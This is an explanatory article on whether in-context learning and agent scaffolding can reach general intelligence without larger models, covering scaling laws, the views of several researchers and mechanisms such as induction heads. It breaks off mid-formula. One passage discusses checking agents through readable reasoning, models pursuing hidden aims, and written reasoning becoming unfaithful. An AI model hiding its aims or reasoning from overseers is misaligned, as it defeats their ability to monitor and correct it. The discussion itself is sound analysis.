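# In-context learning and agent scaffolding as an alternative to larger models on the path to general intelligence

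## What is scaled in an AI system, and what is built around it

In-context learning and agent scaffolding are two ways to extend what a language model can do without changing the model. With in-context learning, the model learns a task from examples, instructions or feedback in its input. With agent scaffolding, software around the model gives it tools, a memory and repeated turns at the task. Some researchers and developers think the two together could bring a trained model to general intelligence without the need for ever larger models, while others doubt it. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "scaling" to mean several things with different costs.

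### The model and its context

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion. Large language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In GPT-3's text, a token averages about 0.7 of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software builds an answer one token at a time by picking a next token, adding it to the end of the sequence and running the model again.

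Training sets a model's weights. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The average error of these predictions is called the loss. Post-training then changes the weights further. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts whole tasks and a training program makes its actions more or less probable according to a score. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models and software, lists two sources for the score: a check with a definite result, such as whether a program passes its tests, or a learned judgement, such as a model of what people prefer.

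Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, but the contents of its context window change. The context window is the text and other data the model can take into account at one time. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,400 words. The model has no memory between calls, and a chat program makes it seem to remember by resending the earlier conversation with each new message.

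The term "in-context learning" comes from the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which tested whether a model could perform a new task from its prompt alone, with no further training. A "few-shot" prompt contained as many worked examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unfinished case for the model to complete. One prompt on the use of new words defined a "whatpu" as a small, furry animal native to Tanzania and gave an example sentence about seeing some very cute whatpus. It then defined "to do a farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast, and left the example sentence blank. GPT-3 wrote a sentence about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles".

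In a more measurable test, GPT-3 had to recover a word whose letters were separated by random punctuation or spaces. It got 8% right from an instruction alone, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. Larger models in the same family gained more from the examples than smaller ones. Brown and his co-workers left open whether the model learns such tasks from scratch or recognises something from its training.

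### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

The case for building models of GPT-3's size came from measurement. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many networks, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss falls along a power law as any one of three quantities grows: the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, or the training compute. The other two must not hold it back. For size the law is

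L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95. The exponent for compute is 0.050, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. These are small returns on large outlays, but they held over several orders of magnitude, and a developer could forecast the loss of a model before paying to train it.

The same work supplies the two rules of thumb for cost. Running a model on one token takes about 2N arithmetic operations, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. In training, the model must also work backwards from each error to find how every weight contributed to it, which costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N per token, and over the whole training run:

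training compute ≈ 6ND

For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, this comes to about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. In "mixture of experts" models, which send each token through only part of the network, N in both formulas is the number of weights active on a given token, which can be far below the total.

How should a developer divide a fixed budget between N and D? Kaplan's group favoured size: with ten times the compute, a model about 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reopened the question with over 400 training runs and fitted the formula

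L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is never wholly predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by too little training. The researchers concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the difference from the earlier study to its learning-rate schedule, which sets how adjustments to the weights shrink during training. The earlier study had used the same schedule for short and long runs, which made small amounts of data look less useful than they were.

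They tested the conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an existing model, had used the same training compute with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also needs about a quarter as much compute to run. Its ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a standard figure (GPT-3 had fewer than two). The derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio stays nearly constant as compute budgets grow only because the fitted α and β happen to be nearly equal.

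These laws are fitted to data, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, classes them as local empirical models whose slopes can differ between experimental regimes. They also predict loss, which is not the same as ability. In the GPT-3 experiments, loss fell smoothly with size, but the 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time, while the full model was almost always right. Brown and colleagues expected that scaling up pure prediction would eventually hit limits, and named reinforcement learning and training on images among the likely supplements.

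### Agents and harnesses

A model by itself takes in text, puts out text and stops. It is not yet an agent by the definition in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), because it lacks at least a memory that lasts from one call to the next and tools to act with. The harness, also called the "scaffold" or "scaffolding", is everything around the model that makes up for this: prompts, tools, memory, the control loop and the rules for what enters the context. Usage varies somewhat, and Hugging Face sometimes reserves "scaffolding" for the model's instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the program that calls the model and carries out its requests. An agent is a model and a harness working together on a task over many steps. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) give their students the equation "Agentic LLM = LLM +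 Harness".

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) instead defines a harness by its purpose, as a system that gives the model exactly the context it needs at every step and nothing irrelevant or misleading. This definition ties the harness to in-context learning, because a model with fixed weights can only learn from its context as it works, and the harness largely determines what that context contains.

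### Five things a developer can increase

| What increases | Effect on the weights | Where the cost falls |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | There are more of them | Training, and every token the model later processes |
| Pretraining data and compute | Same number, different values | Training |
| Post-training | Same number, values shifted towards chosen tasks | Training |
| Inference compute (the computation spent each time the model runs) | None | Every use |
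| The harness and its context | None | Engineering, plus the extra tokens in every use |

Take an everyday job. A shop's invoicing program sometimes charges tax twice, and nobody who wrote it still works there.

A larger model would probably predict code more accurately and store more knowledge of programming languages and tax rules, but each token would cost more. More pretraining at the same size could bring some of the same benefit without raising the running cost. Neither would put this shop's private code into the weights, so the model can use that code only when it is in the context. Post-training might consist of thousands of other repair jobs graded by automatic tests, after which the model would be more likely to reproduce a fault before trying to fix it. With more inference compute, the model could reason longer or write ten candidate repairs instead of one, although something must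 then pick the right one.

The harness gives the model access to information and tools. The coding systems that *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) surveys connect the model to the stored code, a terminal for running commands, and a sandbox, which is an isolated copy where mistakes do no harm. These systems plan a change, run it, then accept, revise or undo it depending on the test results. Without a harness, a person has to find the relevant files, paste them into the prompt, try out the answer and report any error message back to the model.

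In practice the five overlap. A harness that returns every failed test to the model also increases inference compute, because the model has to process more tokens. Post-training often takes place inside a harness, so that the model's weights adapt to the tools it will later use. When several of the five change at once, an agent's improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

### Size and compute are different quantities

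An alternative to larger models can still use as much compute as they do. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used the same amount of compute in training. The same can happen when a model is running. Suppose an agent processes two million tokens while looking for the tax bug. By the 2N rule, a 70-billion-parameter model would need 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. A 280-billion-parameter model would need four times as many, so the smaller model could make four attempts with the compute the larger one uses for one. Whether those four attempts would succeed more often than the larger model's one has to be tested by experiment.

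Longer contexts also take more computation per token, because the model has to relate each token to those before it. The 2N rule leaves this computation out. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, it is small for short texts and equals 2N when the number of tokens in the context reaches 12 times the network's width. For a network as wide as GPT-3, that would be about 147,000 tokens, if every token attends to every earlier one. Many newer designs avoid part of this computation.

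A single repair still uses far less compute than a training run. Pretraining takes about 6ND operations and running the model takes about 2N per token, so a model must process three times its training tokens before running it has used as much compute as pretraining. For GPT-3, that is 900 billion tokens. A service with millions of users can reach that total, though one shop never will. A developer who expects heavy use therefore has a reason to keep the model small and train it for longer than the 2022 law recommends.

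A claim that general intelligence is possible "without scaling" might mean without larger models, without more training compute, or without more compute of any kind. Evidence for the first claim, the weakest, gives little support to the last, the strongest. Van Duijn and colleagues see a growing role for learning at inference time, when someone is using the model. Such a shift could increase total compute without increasing model size.

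### What counts as general intelligence

Broadly, general intelligence is the ability to do, or learn to do, most cognitive work that people do. Writers have proposed stricter and looser definitions, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts two from 2023. Bubeck and colleagues claimed that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI) because it could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Morris and colleagues graded systems on depth, meaning how well a system performs a task, and breadth, meaning how many kinds of task it can perform.

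*A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires an AGI to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with tests adapted from human psychology. Ten areas of ability contribute up to 10 points each, and 100% signifies AGI. GPT-4, which an earlier paper said showed "sparks" of AGI, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Newer systems have since appeared, but GPT-4's age doesn't explain why the two papers judged it differently. *A Definition of AGI* requires parity across all ten areas, so high scores in some can't make up for the zero that both GPT-4 and GPT-5 received in one.

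The dispute over harnesses depends largely on whether the test is given to the model alone or to the model with its harness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, counts long-term memory storage among the main deficits that the psychological tests expose. It also points out that the definition behind those tests does not settle whether prompted performance is enough. Suppose the agent fixes the tax bug, writes a page of notes on how the invoicing code works, and a week later uses the notes to fix the next fault in half the time. Judged by its work, the agent has learned something lasting. But its weights have not changed, and if the test removes the notes, it will perform as it did before.

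## The argument and the five premises it needs

The argument for reaching general intelligence through context and a harness extends the small example of the agent's notes to most of the cognitive work that people do. Written out step by step, it rests on five premises:

1. Enlarging the pretrained model brings falling returns, or has become unnecessary.
2. A model with fixed weights can learn new tasks from its context.
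3. A harness lets the model gather its own context and keep working for a long time.
4. The gains from learning in context and from the harness are large beside those from better models, and they last when better models arrive.
5. Nothing essential to general intelligence requires changing the weights on the job.

For the shop with the faulty invoicing program, premise 2 means that the model can work out how the shop's code behaves by reading it. Premise 3 means that the agent can find the code itself and keep working on the job for weeks. If premise 4 is true, next year's model would do worse without a harness than this year's model with one, and would still gain from having one. Premise 5 implies that notes and records can do for the agent whatever years in the job do for a programmer. Premise 1 is the reason not to wait for a larger model.

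Premise 1 claims both that returns from larger models are falling and that the models already in use are good enough, and these claims differ greatly in strength. In one sense returns have been falling since the first scaling laws, and developers knew this and kept paying for larger models. Falling returns count against building a larger model only if it would cost more than it is worth, and even then the existing models might not be good enough.

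### A strong and a weak version

In the strong version of the argument, today's models are sufficient and the remaining work is engineering. In the weak version, context and the harness supply most of what is missing while the models keep improving. The two versions depend on the five premises in different ways.

| Premise | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Larger models | Today's models are good enough | Not required; models may keep growing |
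| 2. Learning in context | Can teach today's models whatever they still lack | Can fill most of the gaps that training leaves |
| 3. Long work | Today's models can stay on course for as long as a job lasts | Later models can |
| 4. Size of the gains | Large enough to close the whole remaining distance | Larger than the gains from better models, and still there when those models arrive |
| 5. Fixed weights | No exceptions | A few exceptions do no harm |

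The strong version is easier to test in principle, because engineers can freeze a model and see how far they can take it. If they fall short, though, someone can always blame poor engineering. The weak version is more plausible but harder to test, because measuring "most of what is missing" requires a way to divide the credit between a model and a harness that are both changing.

### Herd: a language model as one part of a mind

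Seth Herd modelled complex human thought with neural networks for about 23 years before turning to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. His *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023) starts from human psychology. A cognitive architecture is a computer model of how a mind's faculties work together. *Language model cognitive architecture*, a reference entry Herd edited, applies the term to systems in which a language model does much of the cognitive work, while other components give the system goals and fill gaps in the model's abilities.

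Herd compares a language model on its own to a person with excellent automatic command of language but no executive function (the ability to direct one's own thinking) or episodic memory (a record of particular events). In an ordinary chat, the user supplies the executive function by setting the goal, writing the prompt, judging the answer and deciding whether to try again. AutoGPT, a program that ran a language model in a loop, moved most of these jobs into software. The user still entered a goal, but a scripted prompt made the model divide it into subgoals. The model then acted on one of them, for instance by searching the web. The program called the model again to judge whether the subgoal was complete, and either repeated the attempt or moved on. For memory, the program searched text files it had saved earlier and pasted passages that resembled the present situation into the context.

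Herd expects a lot from such additions because each should make the others more useful. He imagines an agent that fails to order a hairbrush. One extra call to the model identifies the difficult part of the task. If the problem was placing the order, the agent can search its memory for earlier orders on similar websites. If it couldn't find a hairbrush, it can search for occasions when one was called something else. Better self-direction therefore makes the same memory more useful. If gains compound like this, premise 4 becomes much more likely.

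Herd argued mostly by analogy, and he conceded that AutoGPT had accomplished little of real use and often got stuck in loops or wandered off its task. Some of his remedies, such as putting the long-term goal back into the context at intervals, were still untried. He also allowed that larger models might overtake the approach, and he thought scaffolding was unlikely to turn the models of the day into an AI that could threaten humanity, the threshold that concerned him. Elsewhere he has suggested that language models might need hardly any more scaling to make general intelligence possible, while admitting that it is hard to guess how far the approach will go. He therefore takes the strong version of the argument seriously, although his detailed case supports the weak version.

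### Christiano: unused improvements and visible reasoning

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued in 2023 that researchers should publish what language-model agents can and cannot do. Part of his argument was economic. Companies were investing billions in larger models. If they invested only millions in agents, and agents mattered for overall performance, a small further investment could bring a large and sudden improvement. He called this an "overhang" and considered it risky. Making the easy improvements early would leave fewer for later, and he guessed that each day of progress gained now through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day. On this view, the gains in premise 4 are real, but the easiest ones run out.

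Christiano also thought this route was safer than building larger models. The kind of agent he had in mind divides a task into parts that people understand and passes results between them in readable language, so an observer can check each step. In the invoicing case, the record might show that the agent read the tax module, identified a rounding function as a possible cause and tested it. A larger model that produced a corrected file in a single step would leave no such record. And if the harness contributes more of the ability, a system can reach a given level with a weaker model, which is less able to pursue hidden aims.

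None of this commits him to premise 1. He attributed the recent progress of language models mainly to scale and general gains in efficiency. In the discussion that followed, he agreed that the more complex agents of the time added only a little, and based his expectations on the trend. He also doubted that agents relying on written reasoning alone would stay competitive. He preferred to improve performance by dividing tasks up, and then to train the model on the results, so that some of the harness's contribution would end up in the weights.

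Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disputed the claims about both performance and safety. He knew of almost no task on which handing subproblems to separate processes beat a well-written prompt. He expected developers instead to train agents end to end, using reinforcement learning on long, complicated tasks, which would move the planning inside the network, where no one could read it. Another participant offered a counterexample, Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code. Its developers had shown by experiment that the separate parts of its harness mattered. The same participant pointed out that training is expensive and running a model is comparatively cheap, so someone will often build a passable harness for a task long before anyone trains a model to do it unaided.

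Habryka accepted the example but suspected that people outside the large companies build elaborate harnesses because they cannot retrain the model. He thought a company that owns the model would train it for the task and add a much simpler harness. If he is right, a harness gives only a temporary benefit to those who cannot train the model, and the "they last" part of premise 4 is false.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about visible reasoning than their exchange suggests. Habryka expected written reasoning to become a less faithful account of how a model reaches its answers. Christiano expected the same for questions of any fixed difficulty, since a better model can answer them without writing anything down. But he also expected written reasoning and tools to gain a growing advantage over instant answers on the hardest problems, where an inspector most needs a record. Herd also hopes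 for readable agents, but warns that capable agents will produce far more text than people could read, so finding the important passages will require software.

### Aschenbrenner and Amodei: context on top of scaling

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the weak version "unhobbling" in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, and that is now its best-known name. He attributed progress to more compute, more efficient algorithms and unhobbling. In his account, a newly trained model has abilities it cannot use, like a person who must answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Room to reason, tools, a longer context and a harness help the model use those abilities. Some post-training does too, and because it changes the weights, unhobbling covers more than context and the harness. Aschenbrenner expected unhobbling to turn chatbots into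 something more like a remote colleague. He also expected compute to keep growing steeply, and his forecast combined the two. His essays therefore support premises 3 and 4, but not the idea that scaling can stop.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, combines the two in another way. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, asked him what the field was now scaling. Amodei answered with a hypothesis he had first written down in 2017, that clever new methods matter little compared with a few basic things: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two items that keep the arithmetic of training stable. He said that pretraining still brings gains and that reinforcement learning now follows the same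 pattern, with performance rising by roughly equal steps each time the length of training grows by the same factor. He gave no figures for Anthropic's models and has a commercial interest in them, so this is testimony rather than measurement, but he is in a position to know, and he flatly denies premise 1.

On premise 5, Amodei is close to the opposite camp. He told Patel that training of this kind together with in-context learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners. That is a higher bar than general intelligence as the term is usually used. He said there may be gaps, though he expected training and in-context learning to cover a large part of the distance. Anthropic is also working on a single model that retains what it learns. He describes in-context learning as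 somewhat weaker and shorter-lived than what a person learns on the job. A million tokens of context is about 700,000 words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute about 47 hours, a little more than a working week.

Patel asked Amodei why companies pay for training environments that teach a model to use one particular office program if models can learn on the fly. Amodei replied that the aim is to train on a broad range of tasks. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of texts and generalised poorly. GPT-2, trained on text from all over the web, could take a list of house sizes and prices and continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line to data it had never seen. He expects reinforcement learning to go the same way, expanding from mathematics contests to code to many other tasks, until the model can cope with tasks outside its training. If he is right, large-scale training produces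 the ability in premise 2, and more training should strengthen it. The strong version of the argument is then true only if training has already produced as much of this ability as general intelligence requires. Amodei does not claim that it has. He said that the "country of geniuses" clearly does not exist yet, and put the chance of it arriving at 90% within ten years and roughly 50% within one to three years.

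### Who thinks scaling has run its course

None of these four holds premise 1, though Herd suggests that little more scaling may be necessary. The premise's best-known supporters want to build something else. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who sees 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that has given way to a second age of research, with larger computers. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is working on "world models", which learn to predict the consequences of actions from sights and sounds as well as words. He would presumably think that improving the harness around a language model means working on the wrong component.

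AAAI (2025), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional body for researchers, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, 76% considered it unlikely or very unlikely. The survey received 475 responses, 67% of them from people working mainly in academia and 19% from corporate research, and about a fifth of the respondents were students. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports the result as 76% of all 475 respondents. But respondents chose which topics to answer, and slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied systems, so the 76% may represent far fewer people.

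The survey also supports premise 1 less than it first appears to. "Current AI approaches" can include reinforcement learning, tools and agents as well as larger models, and a respondent who expects all of these to fail does not expect a harness to succeed. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the skills current systems lack include long-term planning and continuous learning, which premises 3 and 5 require a harness and a context window to provide. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% told AAAI that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. A harness can give a language model symbolic tools, such as a calculator or a program that checks proofs. The respondents may have had that in mind or an altogether different design, so this result could favour either side.

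Defenders of scaling reply that it still produces gains. Transformer finds little hard evidence that the gains will stop soon, and describes the contrary view as mostly a hunch that so crude a method could not produce superintelligence. An unbroken record of gains cannot show that scaling will lead to general intelligence, and LeCun's "just" allows for scaling to be useful without being sufficient. But premise 1 concerns larger models as they are, and the doubters have so far offered expert judgement, while the other side can point to results. This weakens only the strong version of the argument, since the weak version does not need premise 1.

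### Opponents of the other premises

Rich Sutton objects to premise 2. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" prefers general methods that use more computation to hand-built knowledge. As Patel paraphrases his objection, a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and purpose-built environments to learn a spreadsheet program.

LeCun and other advocates of world models are the main opponents of premise 3. According to Transformer, they suspect that language models are unreliable in long tasks because they lack a good model of cause and effect, which a control loop around the language model would not supply.

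Habryka's prediction that training will absorb what the harness does is aimed at premise 4.

Patel himself is the most persistent critic of premise 5. He argues that people become valuable over months in a job, and that an AI that can't do the same will change the world much less than its makers expect.

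## How a fixed model learns from its context

Premise 2 holds that a model can learn new tasks from its context without the weight changes that training makes. Similarly, a spreadsheet formula that fits a line to a column of figures predicts different values when the figures change, even though the formula stays the same. If training has produced weights that work like such a formula, the learning happens in the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer. Researchers disagree about which procedures of this kind language models contain and how general they are.

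### Attention and induction heads

Most large language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and revise these vectors layer by layer. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head uses each token's vector to compute a query (what to search for), a key (what a search can match) and a value (what to pass on). It then scores how well the current token's query matches each earlier token's key. Softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to one. The head mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the current token's vector. The model's weights determine how the head computes queries, keys and values, but which earlier tokens get a large share depends on the text.

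Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced a simple form of learning to two attention heads in different layers. The first head adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. When the current token is A, the second head, called the induction head, finds an earlier token whose record contains A. That token, B, followed A earlier in the text, and the induction head makes B more probable as the next token.

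Induction heads make a model more likely to predict that a token will be followed by whatever followed it earlier in the context. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, a model that has seen "Durs" followed by "leys" gets better at predicting "leys" the next time. The same mechanism makes it worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed both earlier cases of "Mrs". The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, and Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running a model on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of language doesn't help.

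One measure of in-context learning compares the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. Early in training, the loss on the later token is lower by less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms). Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the gap jumps to roughly 0.4 nats, so the model gives the actual next token about 1.5 times the probability when it has the extra context. Induction heads form in the same period. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived, for a minimal version of the task, that the training time induction heads need to form grows with the square of the context length.

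Networks with one layer develop neither induction heads nor the jump in in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single layer could use each token's predecessor, one-layer networks learned from context too. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only networks removed almost all their in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, so the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning at every size was a hypothesis. It relied on looser matching, in which A and B need only resemble the earlier pair.

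In a later experiment, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) disabled the induction heads of somewhat larger models during a synthetic prediction task. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but still beat chance, which suggests that it also had other ways to do the task. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

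The gap of 0.4 nats is about the same in models of very different sizes, although in the GPT-3 experiments larger models gained more from examples. The two measures differ in that the loss gap is an average over ordinary text. A large model also already predicts the 50th token better, so improving by the same amount from there is probably harder.

### Selecting a task: the Bayesian account

Copying what came next last time does not explain how a model works out what kind of task a prompt contains. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents hang together. A short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and a model that has recognised the pattern predicts the rest better. They call such a pattern a concept, and write the model's prediction as

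p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The first factor is the prediction under a given concept, and the second is the probability of that concept given the prompt. The integral adds up their products over all concepts. As the prompt includes more examples, the second factor concentrates on one concept.

Suppose a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". For simplicity, assume there are only two possible concepts, nationality and occupation, and that they are equally probable at the start. Assume also that "German" and "Indian" each have a probability of 0.8 under nationality and 0.1 under occupation. The first example makes nationality 8 times as probable as occupation, and the second makes it 64 times as probable, which gives nationality a probability of about 98%. The prediction for Curie therefore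 comes almost entirely from the nationality concept, and the most probable next word is "Polish".

Xie and colleagues proved that this kind of selection can work even though prompts look unlike real documents. A prompt might go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", for example, which no biography would do. The proof requires each example to carry more information about the task than the odd format obscures. It covers only text generated by a family of simple random processes, and it assumes that the prompt's concept is one of those behind the training data. On this account, the model uses the examples to select among abilities it already has. If in-context learning involved nothing more, premise 2 would hold only for tasks that training had covered.

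There is also evidence that language models are not strict Bayesians. A Bayesian's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after one more observation. *AutoElicit* (2024), which uses language models as a source of expert knowledge, cites a finding from the same year that they violate this requirement on data whose order should not matter. The finding rules out exact Bayesian inference, but models could still use examples to narrow down the task approximately.

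### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

In another theory, a model can fit a rule it has never encountered. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which calculates how the error changes with each weight and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attention layer can carry out such a step on the examples in its context without changing its own weights.

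Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), each an input and an output, and ask for the output at 3. The rule to fit is output = w × input, starting from w = 0. Half the sum of the squared errors is

L(w) = ½[(1w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²]

At w = 0 the slope of this function is −(2·1 + 4·2) = −10. With a step size of 0.2, gradient descent moves w to 0 + 0.2·10 = 2, and the prediction is 2·3 = 6.

Now let an attention layer use each example's input as the key, its output as the value, and the new input, 3, as the query. The layer is "linear", meaning that it leaves out softmax and simply multiplies each value by the product of key and query. With the factor 0.2 built into its weights, it computes

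0.2·(2·1·3 + 4·2·3) = 0.2·(6 + 24) = 6

The answers agree because the sums are the same. Gradient descent adds up output times input over the examples and then multiplies by the query, while attention multiplies by the query first and then adds. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the error over the examples, so their step size here would be 0.4.)

If the examples change to (1, 3) and (2, 6), the same layer computes 0.2·(9 + 36) = 9, the correct output for a rule that triples its input. The layer's weights have not changed, and it never represents w explicitly. With a step size of 0.1, a single layer would output only 3 for the original examples. A second layer, working on the remaining errors, would reach 4.5 and a third 5.25, so adding layers can have the same effect as repeating training steps.

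Training sets the step size, which suits inputs of a certain range. Given (2, 4) and (4, 8), which also follow the doubling rule, the layer with step size 0.2 computes 0.2·(24 + 96) = 24, but the correct answer is 6. In experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, trained layers also got worse outside their training range, just as gradient descent with a fixed step did.

The construction only proves that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, the researchers trained single linear attention layers on new random regression problems. The layers made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, and after rescaling, their weights roughly matched the construction. Deeper networks beat plain gradient descent and behaved like a variant that also transforms the inputs. When inputs and outputs arrived as separate tokens, as they would in ordinary text, the first layer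 learned to join each pair by copying from the neighbouring token, and the second layer then performed the gradient step. The copying resembles the first half of an induction circuit.

These were small networks on simple problems, and ordinary attention with softmax followed the construction less closely. The researchers expected the construction to explain only a limited part of what transformers do. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) goes further and treats in-context learning in networks trained expressly for it as a different phenomenon from in-context learning in language models, which acquired the ability without such training. The paper cites a network trained on straight lines and cosine curves that failed on combinations of the two.

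### Recognising a task and learning one

A good score on a few-shot prompt fits either theory, because the model may have recognised a task it already knew or learned a new one. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) call these task recognition and task learning, and separate them by changing the labels on the examples. They tested models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families on 16 classification datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a review is favourable.

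| Condition | Labels on the examples | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | The correct words, such as "positive" | Recognition and learning |
| Random | The usual words, assigned at random | Recognition |
| Abstract | Arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, assigned consistently, with no description of the task | Learning |

With random labels, the smallest GPT-3 model, at 350 million parameters, still scored about 10 points above guessing after eight examples, because it could identify the task from the reviews and the words "positive" and "negative". Larger models and more examples improved on this only slightly. With abstract labels, small models hardly benefited from more examples, but the largest improved steeply. With 16 examples, GPT-3 and the largest OPT model did as well as they did with the correct words, while the largest LLaMA model improved but did not catch up. On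 harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, performance rose less with model size.

The task learning in this experiment is modest. Suppose the shop's invoicing program marks tax categories 1, 2 and 3, and nobody recorded what the numbers mean. A model that already knows about reduced tax rates only has to learn from past invoices that 2 means the reduced rate. Pan and colleagues' test was similar, because their models already knew what a favourable review was. They acknowledge that a model might be matching even the new labels to patterns it learned in training, in which case the apparent task learning would be an advanced form of recognition.

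A survey, *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), treats combining known rules as a step between using one known rule and learning a new kind. In its proposed tests, a robot might have to infer from an example that it should use a familiar bin, combine constraints it already knows, or choose slots by size when its training included no rules of that kind.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested the middle step, combination, with made-up words. A prompt defines endings for "small", "big", "one" and "many", then gives examples of three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um". The model must complete the fourth, "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and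 three were in between. When the researchers inserted the internal state for a different request, the models that copied could produce a combination already in the prompt but rarely the missing one, so they had represented the request but failed to build the answer.

### Why the variety of training tasks matters

Whether a model recalls tasks or works out new ones depends partly on how many different tasks its training included. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studied this in three artificial settings. In the simplest, each task is an urn with its own mixture of coloured balls, and the network predicts the next draw from the previous ones.

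A network trained on just two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, could use either of two strategies to predict draws from a new urn. If 60 of the first 100 draws are red, a memorising strategy matches them to the 80% urn, which fits far better than the other, and predicts red with a probability of 80%. A general strategy counts the draws and predicts about 60%. Memorising works better for the two known urns, because a few draws are enough to tell them apart, but it gives a confident wrong answer for the new one.

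Both strategies are Bayesian, but the memorising strategy's prior covers only the tasks seen in training, while the general strategy's prior covers the wider family they come from. In regression problems, the general strategy amounts to fitting a line to the examples. Gradient steps can approximate this, so the Bayesian and gradient-descent theories of in-context learning are more compatible than they seem.

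Wurgaft and colleagues predict which strategy a network will use from a trade-off between accuracy on the training data and simplicity:

log odds of memorising over generalising = γ·T^(1−α)·ΔL − C

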